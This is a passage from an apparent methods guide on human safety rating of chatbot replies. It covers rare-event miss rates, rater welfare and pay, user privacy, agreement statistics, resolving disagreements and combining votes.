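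Epping and colleagues did not test how long a session should last, but other experiments suggest that what people see at the start affects their later answers. In the blood-cell study by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, novices who received feedback on a block with few blasts were still reluctant to call a cell a blast in the next block, when blasts were common and feedback had stopped. *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe's large study of skin-lesion judgements, also found that prevalence and feedback have lasting effects. A sensible starting point is a short practice block with feedback and many unsafe items, repeated after breaks.

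The team can measure how long the benefit of the practice block lasts by placing unsafe gold items early and late in the session and giving raters no feedback on them. It would need about 60 of these items at each point, pooled across raters, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in misses from 10% to 30%. Fatigue could also cause more misses late in the session, and another practice block may not help with that.

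Recalibration needs enough unsafe gold items to fit the formula. A set of 500 that matched traffic would usually contain one or none, so the team has to add more and then correct for the higher prevalence. Suppose half of the gold items are unsafe, and the formula correctly gives a reply a 90% chance of being unsafe in that mixture, or odds of 9 to 1. In random traffic, the odds before anyone reads the reply are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. The team makes this correction by subtracting ln(999), or about 6.9, from β. Without it, the recalibrated probabilities would greatly exaggerate how much of the traffic is unsafe.

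### From blood cells to chatbot replies

A cell either is a blast or isn't, even when experts disagree. Three specialists all agreed on 547 of the 748 cell images that Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe used. But for disputed replies like the one about Mount Everest, feedback and recalibration will bring raters closer to the team's view, whether or not that view is good.

Prevalence was also much higher in the experiments than in the invented traffic. Even in the hardest condition, the students saw a blast in one of every ten pictures, and the field experiment's 20% is 200 times the prevalence in the invented traffic. The queue of flagged conversations, where about one in twelve is unsafe, is a closer match. Epping and colleagues warn that the bias may differ in content moderation.

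There is much less evidence on text and AI outputs. Levari and colleagues' experiment with research proposals shows that rarity can change how people judge text, but there it made people less strict about what they counted as unethical. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with an AI programming agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were easy to overlook. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. This shows that people can miss serious faults in AI output, but not that they miss more when faults are rare.

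The team can measure the effect in its own raters by copying the mammogram study. Suppose 20 raters together read 4,000 random conversations a day, of which about four are unsafe. Secretly adding two conversations a day that experts have already judged unsafe would raise the prevalence only from 0.1% to 0.15%. After 25 working days, the team would have results for 50 added conversations. If raters missed 15, the miss rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The team could then give the same 50 conversations to other raters in a queue where half the items are unsafe. Using the same rating software and instructions for both groups would avoid the change of setting that complicated the hospital study.

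## Protecting raters and the users whose conversations are read

The queue that best reduces missed cases is also the most unpleasant to work through. A rater who reads 200 conversations a day, half of them unsafe, sees about 2,000 unsafe replies in 20 working days. Most evidence on how this affects people comes from content moderators, who decide what online platforms should remove.

### What repeated exposure does to people

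*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On average, the moderators spent three hours a day on potentially distressing material and reported about 13 unwanted memories of it in two weeks. On questionnaires, 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and almost half scored above the cut-off for depression.

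The researchers also gave questionnaires and clinical interviews to 19 US moderators and 26 people who labelled ordinary data or worked in technical support:

| | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 5 | 4 |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 | 0 |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 8 | 8 |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 | 0 |
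| Major depression in the past, by interview | 11 | 7 |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 2 | 10 |

The questionnaires probably overstate how many moderators have PTSD, since interviewers diagnosed it in far fewer. The paper also reports that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group. If three cases were spread at random among the 45 people, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms much higher on average, but they scored symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. Every moderator met that requirement because the definition includes repeated exposure at work, while only one person in the comparison group did.

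Nobody assessed these moderators before they took the job, so some may already have been unwell. Gauthier and colleagues say their study does not show that moderation causes mental illness.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 17% of students in an earlier study. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This is consistent with the content causing harm, but people who are already distressed may also find more of what they see distressing.

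Raters of chatbot replies mostly read text, while moderators also see images and video. Red-teamers do a different job because they role-play with a model to create the harmful content, as *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that there is little psychological research on red-teamers. A team should expect the work to hurt some of its raters but can't predict how many.

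### Consent, screening and daily limits

People can only consent to this work if they know what it involves. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli quotes a 2025 Guardian report about a technical writer in Texas who took a job as a "writing analyst". On her first day she found she would be rating and moderating AI output. Clear warnings matter even more for crowd workers, who are less likely to have a human resources department or mental health support, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025).

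A useful warning includes the kinds of content, their approximate share of the queue and how to leave. Some people will decline, and they may differ from those who accept. If people who have lost a relative to suicide avoid replies about self-harm, a survey of what the public finds harmful will underrepresent them. This matters less when raters apply a detailed written policy. Either way, the team should record how many people declined.

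Some employers also screen applicants. The outsourcing company TaskUs tests candidates' psychological traits before hiring moderators, according to *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025). Everyone in the study had gone through the screening, so the study cannot show whether it protects moderators. Screening could also select raters who are unusually hard to upset, which would bias their ratings of how upsetting a reply is.

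There is little evidence on where to set a daily limit. *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on toxic memes, gave its raters 50 items a day and a 15-minute wellbeing session. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours of exposure and symptoms, but most of their moderators spent four hours or less on distressing content, so the study is weak evidence about an eight-hour day. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators with weekly or monthly exposure were about as distressed as those with less. Rotating raters so that nobody sees such content every day may therefore help.

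A daily limit on the unsafe replies each rater sees can make raters miss more of them if the team applies it carelessly. Suppose the invented chatbot's team allows each rater 20 unsafe replies a day and spreads them over 200 conversations. The share of unsafe replies in the queue falls from 50% to 10%, which makes raters more likely to miss them. The team would do better to keep the share at 50% and shorten the session to 40 conversations, which take 80 minutes. It then needs five times as many raters for the same number of labels, and more people see some of the unsafe material.

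### Skipping, blurring and summaries

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends letting raters opt out of harmful content and spreading difficult items across a team. But raters are more likely to skip the worst items, which can distort the results. Suppose raters are assigned 10,000 random conversations, of which 10 are unsafe, and skip 4 of the unsafe ones and 100 of the safe ones. The team would report an unsafe rate of about 0.06% instead of 0.1%, whether it ignores the skipped conversations or counts them as safe.

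The team can correct this by sending all 104 skipped conversations to raters who have agreed to read them, which takes about three and a half hours. It should rotate these raters too, because about 1 in 26 of the skipped conversations is unsafe, compared with 1 in 1,000 in ordinary traffic.

Blurring disturbing images appears to protect viewers less than they think. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images in colour, in greyscale or with a blur. Most of the images were disturbing. The three groups had similar changes in mood and anxiety and similar numbers of unwanted memories. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Most of those who chose greyscale or blur believed it had softened the images, but they did no better on these measures.

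Blurring didn't seem to reduce accuracy either, but the researchers compared accuracy only on 14 obvious violations, after removing people who got more than three of them wrong. They also fixed the amount of blur, whereas an earlier study found that moderators were in a better mood when they could adjust it themselves.

For text, a summary is better used to warn raters about a conversation than to replace it, and raters should open the full text before they label it. A summary can omit the detail that makes a reply unsafe. For example, "The chatbot discussed the user's medicine" would be a fair summary of both a safe reply and one that said "You were right to stop the tablets."

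### Counselling

Savio and colleagues followed 311 TaskUs moderators who could attend resilience training during paid working time. Over roughly their first year, the moderators' trauma symptoms did not rise significantly, while burnout rose slightly. This is encouraging, but the study had no untrained comparison group, and the researchers all work for TaskUs. Only 131 moderators completed the third survey, and those who were struggling may have left.

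In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer trauma symptoms but no significant difference in general distress. About 31% were at least somewhat concerned about confidentiality, and this group was worse off on every measure. Employers should keep counselling records away from managers and schedule sessions so that attending doesn't count against a rater's output.

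### Pay and the Kenyan contracts

Paying by the item penalises careful reading. At 50 cents an item, a rater who takes two minutes earns $15 an hour, but one who spends four minutes on a long conversation earns $7.50. This gives raters a reason to skim, avoid difficult items or let a chatbot judge for them. Hourly pay removes this penalty, although the team still has to check that raters are working.

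OpenAI's early work in Kenya shows how pay, targets and protections can conflict. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that about three dozen employees of the outsourcing company Sama began labelling text for OpenAI in November 2021. The passages included graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and suicide, and the labels helped train a filter for ChatGPT. Perrigo reviewed payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the workers. The companies disputed parts of their account:

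| | Workers and documents | Company replies |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | Sama: 70; OpenAI: it set no targets |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Sama: available at any time, individually or in groups |

A worker has just over two minutes per passage when reading 250 of them, and nearly eight minutes when reading 70. Some passages ran to more than 1,000 words. Perrigo also reported bonuses for speed and accuracy. All four workers said that the job had left them mentally scarred.

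OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered costs such as infrastructure and supervisors. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content was limited. A client can check such promises by looking at payslips and skip rates and asking the raters.

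Sama ended the work early in 2022. Most of the workers moved to other projects and lost a bonus for explicit content of about $70 a month, when their basic pay was about $170. Others lost their jobs. A bonus like this compensates people for unpleasant work, but it also means they lose income if they opt out. TIME later reported that a former ChatGPT labeller was one of 150 African workers who voted in 2023 to form a content moderators' union.

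More recent complaints come from richer countries too. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and the advocacy group TechEquity. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for that time. The survey may have attracted workers with grievances, but its findings should still worry anyone who uses the labels. Of those given an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% of all respondents regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

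### Reading real users' conversations

In a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. OpenAI called such conversations "among the most sensitive information in your digital life" when it objected to The New York Times's demand for 20 million of them.

In September 2026, Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and sometimes whole conversations. The contractors summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Cox saw internal guides and real prompts, including some in which users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private.

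Contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before they read a conversation. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and can remove too much. Some prompts came with a summary of the user's past activity, which could include where the person might live. A town, a job and an illness together may identify someone even without a name. In its guide, OpenAI tells contractors to escalate any personal information they find.

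Removing details can also make a reply harder to judge. For example, a rater must know the user's country to tell whether a chatbot gave the right crisis hotline. The team could keep the country, delete the town and replace each name with a consistent label such as "sister", so that the conversation still makes sense.

Similar reports had come out about Meta a year earlier. Shibu (2025) reported in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* that contractors reviewing chats with Meta's AI saw phone numbers and email addresses, and that two said they had seen selfies. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may see some under its published policies.

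European law requires companies to tell people what happens to their data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not a later recipient can identify the person. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, argues that OpenAI therefore had to inform users at the outset, even if no contractor could work out who they were. The case did not involve OpenAI, but its reasoning means that a company that removes names must still inform users.

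Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer, but pointed to a help page after the story appeared. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. Anthropic says that it reviews chats only from users who have turned on a setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Asking permission respects users' wishes better than a notice does, but it excludes the conversations of everyone who refuses.

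### Content that only a few people may see

Some material is too dangerous or legally restricted for any ordinary rater. In early 2022, Sama collected 1,400 images for OpenAI in a separate pilot. Perrigo found a billing document that listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI's instructions mentioned illegal categories only after work had begun. OpenAI called it a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, so it could not confirm whether the label was right. Before any collection starts, a contract should specify what the supplier must never collect.

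Dangerous technical replies, such as instructions for growing pathogens, need specialist raters. Ordinary raters would flag harmless textbook procedures and could miss a short hint that solves a difficult step. Showing them these replies would also give them any instructions that work.

The invented chatbot's team could instead have a classifier send suspicious replies directly to three vetted specialists, who read them on a system that prevents copying. If there are 200 such replies a month and each takes 15 minutes to read, having all three specialists read everything takes 150 hours a month. Having two read everything and the third read only the 20 or so they disagree on takes 105 hours, and only two people see most of the recipes. But specialists with similar training may make the same mistakes, and few outsiders could check their work.

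Dividing a recipe among specialists would limit what each one learns, but a step that looks harmless alone may matter when combined with the others. Specialists also need to read a random sample of the replies that the classifier did not flag. Reading it poses little security risk because nearly all of it is harmless, but it takes up the time of people who are hard to replace.

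## Measuring agreement and finding out why raters disagree

When two specialists disagree about a reply, a third can break the tie. The team then has a label but doesn't know whether somebody misread the reply, the policy is unclear, or the specialists have different views of what is dangerous. Teams usually begin by measuring how often raters agree, but the common measures can be very misleading when unsafe outputs are rare.

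### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two of the invented chatbot's raters read the same 1,000 replies:

| | Second rater flags | Second rater passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First rater flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First rater passes | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 990 replies, or 99.0%. But if each had flagged 10 replies at random, they would still have agreed on about 98.0% (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

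κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.9900 − 0.9802)/(1 − 0.9802), or 0.49. Suppose instead that both raters flag 495 replies, both pass 495, and each flags 5 that the other passes. They still agree on 99.0% of replies, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.98.

Kappa depends on how common unsafe conversations are as well as on how accurate the raters are, so a low kappa does not always mean that the raters are bad. Suppose two raters each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and make independent errors. On random traffic from the invented chatbot, they agree on 98.0% of conversations but have a kappa of only 0.07. On a queue where half the conversations are unsafe, they agree on 90.0% and have a kappa of 0.80. Teams should therefore compare kappas only between batches with similar prevalence.

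It also helps to report agreement on positives, the share of all flags that the other rater matched. In the table above, the raters raised 20 flags between them and 10 of those matched, so agreement on positives is 50%. The same calculation for passes gives 99.5%. The team should publish the counts too, because these figures depend on very few replies. If the raters had jointly flagged 3 replies instead of 5, kappa would have been 0.37, and with 7 it would have been 0.58.

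Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with graded scales, on which a large gap can count for more than a small one:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The analyst finds the disagreement expected by chance by pooling everyone's ratings and pairing them at random. Alpha is therefore low when one rater is consistently stricter than another. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, their ratings of the same reply always differ, while random pairs from the pool differ only half the time, so alpha is about −1.

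The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in numerical ratings that comes from real differences between items. If the ICC for a single rater is 0.27, then 27% of the variation comes from the items and the rest from the raters and from error. Averaging ratings makes them more reliable. If a single rater's ICC is r, the average of k raters has an ICC of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), so an ICC of 0.27 rises to 0.53 with three raters and 0.77 with nine. Like kappa, the ICC can be low because the items are too similar, such as when almost every reply deserves a 4 or a 5.

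High agreement can also be misleading, because raters who all accept the same wrong AI suggestion agree perfectly. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling video with AI suggestions, points out that more consistent labels can mean that raters coordinated usefully or that real disagreement disappeared.

### Different causes need different repairs

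The right repair depends on why the raters disagreed. Retraining raters who have found a gap in the policy, for example, only teaches them to stop reporting it. A few quick tests can help to narrow down the cause:

| Possible cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | Ask the raters what they judged, and have them rate the item again | Train the raters or fix the form |
| Policy ambiguity | Ask which words in the policy decided their answer | Revise the policy and relabel |
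| Value pluralism | Spell out the rule, then ask whether they agree with it | Decide whose view counts |
| Missing context | Show more of the conversation | Add the context to the form |

Disagreement caused by an ambiguous policy is hard to separate from disagreement about values, because filling a gap in the policy often means taking a side. For example, a rule on whether the chatbot may ignore a user's remark about stopping their tablets depends on how hard it should press an adult about a medical decision. Once the rule is clear, raters who think it is wrong may apply it anyway, and their disagreement then no longer shows in the labels.

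Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, discuss a similar problem in language inference, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. They conclude that no established method distinguishes disagreement caused by ambiguous text from disagreement caused by unclear guidelines or the raters' habits.

Researchers can fix the guidelines first and then study the disagreement that remains. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules before five people labelled each item. All five people chose different labels for only about 1% of items, and the researchers take this as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. The evidence is weak because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time,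 and an ambiguous rule is more likely to split raters between two labels than among five.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) distinguished uncertainty from disagreement by asking each rater to mark a range of acceptable scores instead of a single point. A wide range meant the rater was unsure. Narrow ranges in different places meant the raters were sure but disagreed.

In one study, crowd workers rated the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia comments, giving each comment a range of scores. Some workers saw only the comment, some also saw the comment it replied to, and some received five extra guidelines that other workers had written after discussing their disagreements. Among the 10% of comments with the widest ranges, showing the earlier comment narrowed the ranges by 25.7%. Among the 10% with the most disagreement between workers, the extra guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2%.

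Each of these groups contained only five comments, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when rated again, even without a repair. But only the repair that matched the problem produced a significant improvement, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Across all 50 comments, the guidelines had no significant effect. Under one guideline, condescending statements were likely to be toxic, but raters could still disagree about which statements were condescending.

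Teams can make disagreements easier to diagnose by planning for them. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends deciding openly how much disagreement is acceptable before labelling starts, and collecting information about raters that is likely to explain their differences. For replies about medicines, that information might include whether a rater has worked in psychiatry or taken the drugs.

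### Working out each rater's rules

Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues, working mostly at Apple, tried to infer each rater's rules from the labels alone. Their Annotator Policy Models work in four steps:

1. **List the concepts.** GPT-4o picked out words and phrases relevant to safety from a public dataset. The researchers removed near-duplicates and grouped related terms, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" under "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.
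2. **Mark the items.** Software recorded which concepts appeared in each text, about ten on average. A concept records that a text mentions a weapon, without judging whether the mention is harmful.
3. **Fit a model to each rater.** One version gives each concept a weight. The other produces rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions weapons, or mentions both a substance and a way of taking it". Both versions treat a text as safe unless its concepts count against it.
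4. **Compare the models.** The researchers removed the rules that two raters shared and read what was left.

In the method's first test, on five AI raters, the models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of labels on texts they had not been fitted to. However, the version with explicit rules caught only 47% to 78% of the texts the raters had called unsafe, so it missed much of what made these raters object.

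In a second test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe, and then separately to treat drugs as safe. Comparing the two fitted models revealed this difference in instructions. They also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that, according to a fitted model, made them unsafe, and checked whether the AI rater changed its label. The models predicted the new label correctly for most of the edited texts, although some edits only added a note that the text was fiction.

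The researchers then studied human raters, using the 350 DICES conversations. They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the safety experts' gold answers, and so found the raters who judged the user's message instead of the reply and those who objected to changes of subject. Some raters also objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't clearly cover such questions, so the researchers classed this objection as policy ambiguity, as they had the objection to changes of subject.

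This classification required human judgment, because the method can show that a rater objects to changes of subject but not why. Elsewhere in the paper, the same objection distinguishes Millennials from older raters, and there the researchers treat it as value pluralism. They acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about but not the reason.

The rules also cannot include exceptions, because the model can only add reasons to call a text unsafe. It can't learn, for example, the medicine clause's exception for severe reactions. The team would have to add a separate concept, such as "tells the user to stop, with no sign of a severe reaction", so they would need to suspect already that the exception matters.

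Individual people may also be less predictable than AI raters. Each DICES rater labelled only 350 conversations, so a rule that combines three concepts may be based on just a few of them. Before acting on a rater's apparent rule, the team should check whether it predicts labels that weren't used to fit it, and then ask the rater about it.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues tested whether experts agree in a field where mistakes can be fatal. They wrote prompts that described mental health problems at three levels of severity, some directly and some through hints. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, producing 360 replies.

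Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to discuss the rating scales and practise on other examples. They then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, with 5 as the best score, without knowing which model had written it:

| Factor | ICC, single rater | Alpha | Average, rater A | Average, rater B | Average, rater C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
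| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and researchers should not rely on data with an alpha below 0.67. Every factor fell below both thresholds.

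The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous subjects. On average, their ratings of replies about suicide were 0.60 points from the group's average for the same reply, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Replies about hallucinations were as disputed as those about suicide. The difference between subjects is small, but seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

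Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different priorities. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B worried that a cold but technically safe reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually doesn't know.

These priorities help explain the scores for boundaries. Rater C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. This rater gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

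The negative alpha on this factor probably comes from Rater C's much lower scores, as in the example of one rater who always gives 4 and another who always gives 2. The paper describes it as "structured disagreement worse than chance", which could suggest that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders. However, the ICC was slightly positive, so on average their rankings were a little alike.

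The rubric may also have contributed. A reply earned a 2 on boundaries if it had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 if it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. Many replies could have recommended a doctor without mentioning that they came from an AI, so they would have met half of each description. Asking raters about the disclaimer and the overstepping separately would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the rubric's wording. The psychiatrists might still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but the policy's owner could then have settled that point.

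The harm ratings are also difficult to interpret. In the printed rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 would mean that Rater C judged the replies almost harmless, but the paper says that Rater C saw the most harm. If the rubric is right, these averages undermine the paper's claim that Rater C was consistently the strictest. All three psychiatrists gave high average scores on the harm scale, so the low ICCs may partly reflect a lack of variation among the replies.

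The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It involved only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. The prompts were invented, and the psychiatrists rated single replies instead of whole conversations. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study cannot separate disagreement between the psychiatrists from inconsistency within each one. It still shows that expertise, a shared rubric and a practice session do not guarantee agreement.

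Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* adds that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and that the psychiatrists split almost evenly on the replies' safety, empathy and correctness. The article doesn't give the figures or explain how the researchers chose the replies, so the poll provides little further evidence.

OpenAI reported much higher agreement, 71% to 77%, among clinicians who judged its models' replies to sensitive conversations. These figures are not directly comparable with the ICCs because percent agreement does not correct for chance. If two clinicians give yes-or-no verdicts and each approves half of the replies, agreement of 71% to 77% gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each approves 80%, the same agreement gives a kappa of only 0.09 to 0.28. The two projects also used different replies and rating forms. On Stanford's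 five-point scales, pairs of psychiatrists gave identical scores 32% to 38% of the time, but matching exactly is much harder with five options than with two.

### Settling disagreements

Most projects that need a single label use adjudication, in which raters discuss their disagreement or another, usually senior, rater decides. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, did both. In its first two stages, two raters discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher decided if they could not agree. In the third stage, three raters voted, and the senior researcher decided the 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) that had no majority.

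Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. Longer discussion might have led them to conform, and agreeing on an answer would have required someone to abandon a defensible approach to treatment. There may also be no correct answer. One psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." These concerns are reasonable, but the researchers did not test adjudication, and a discussion might at least have exposed the problem with the boundaries scale.

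Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested how discussion affects disagreement between raters. Crowd workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. The researchers put workers who disagreed into groups of two or three, had them argue in a text chat, and then let each person vote privately, with the option of calling the case "irresolvable".

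Workers became more accurate on the sentences with known answers after a discussion. Smaller comparison groups that reconsidered their answers without discussion did not improve significantly, even when they could see that others disagreed. This suggests that the arguments helped and that workers were not simply following the majority. *Cicero* (2018), which trained crowd workers to argue about difficult items, also found that discussions with several turns improved accuracy much more than a single exchange of reasons.

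Of the groups that began split two to one, about half settled on the majority's answer, and the rest either stayed divided or adopted the minority's answer. The researchers see this as evidence against groupthink, but the incentives make it hard to be sure. They offered workers a 50-cent bonus for each case on which the whole group voted for the correct answer. Because few cases had an official answer, they ended up paying every group that agreed on a label, so workers had a financial reason to give way.

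Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members thought a case was subjective, its definition was vague or the evidence was contradictory. This supports part of the psychiatrists' case against adjudication. Discussion seems to work best when someone has overlooked a detail or misunderstood a rule, and a colleague can point it out.

A small study of medical experts gives more reason to worry about pressure to agree. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists label 1,920 short recordings of sleeping patients. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the recordings and met in person to discuss 30 of these. They reached a unanimous decision on all 30, although they had no time limit and could have declared a case irresolvable.

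The final decisions matched one technologist's original labels with a kappa of 0.63, another's with 0.50 and the third's with 0.02. Over the full set of recordings, the third technologist had agreed with the majority about as well as the others had. This person may have been wrong about the hard cases and recognised it, or the other two may have been more persuasive. Without an independent answer to compare against, a unanimous decision can't show which explanation is right.

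The discussions did uncover operational failures. The technologists had used different display settings, which made the same signal look larger or smaller. In three cases, settling an earlier disagreement also resolved a later one. Similarly, if two raters disagree about whether the chatbot's third reply endorsed the user's belief that the neighbours are broadcasting thoughts, they may disagree about the next ten replies for the same reason, and settling the first disagreement could resolve the rest.

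Simulated discussions between experts are not yet a good substitute for real ones. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o two experts' conflicting labels on 336 items and had it simulate a debate between them. The result matched the label the experts eventually agreed on only 52% of the time, and 48% when the model also received descriptions of the experts.

Discussing every disagreement in full takes too much time. Suppose raters disagree on 60 of the 600 replies about medicines that the invented chatbot's team checks each month. Having three people discuss each one for ten minutes would take 30 hours of their combined time, while a senior rater working alone for five minutes per reply would need five hours. The team could instead discuss 12 varied examples in six hours of combined time, turn the conclusions into policy, and have raters judge the other 48 again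 under the new wording. The senior rater would then decide only the disagreements that remained.

The team should keep the original labels, let people vote privately after the discussion, and allow them to leave a case unsettled. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a project that used two labels for unsettled cases. "No consensus" meant that the raters disagreed, while "Cannot say" meant they agreed that nobody could tell, for instance because the answer depended on who was speaking. A reply marked "Cannot say" needs more context, and one marked "No consensus" may need a decision from the policy's owner.

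The team can test whether the outcome of a discussion depends on who takes part by giving the same ten disputed replies to four separate groups. If all four reach the same verdicts for similar reasons, they have probably noticed something real about the replies or the policy. If the verdicts vary between groups, or usually follow the most senior person in the group, the team should record those replies as disputed, even if the members of each group agreed with one another.

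## Combining several ratings into one label

When several raters judge the same reply, the team usually needs one label before it can train on the reply or count it. Aggregation is any rule that turns several ratings into one label or score. The simplest rules count votes, while others give more weight to raters who make fewer mistakes.

### Counting votes

Majority vote works only when each item has a true answer, raters make errors independently, and raters are right more often than not. The last condition has to hold for unsafe items alone, because a rater can label almost all conversations correctly and still miss most of the unsafe ones.

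If each of three raters catches an unsafe item with probability p, a majority catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Epping and colleagues use this formula to show that a majority of three is more likely to catch the item than a single rater only if p is above 50%.

A team can also change how many flags it requires. The table applies four rules to one day of the invented traffic. It assumes that each rater wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations and that errors are independent:

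| Rule | Missed if each rater catches 40% | Missed if each rater catches 90% | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One rater | 600 | 100 | 9,990 |
| Any of three flags | 216 | 1 | 29,671 |
| Majority of three | 648 | 28 | 298 |
| All three flag | 936 | 271 | 1 |

If the raters are weak, only the "any flag" rule catches most unsafe conversations. It also raises about 38 false alarms for each unsafe conversation it catches, so it is better for choosing which conversations to review again than for assigning final labels. The second review would take about 1,000 hours, or 1% of the time three raters would need to read the whole day's traffic.

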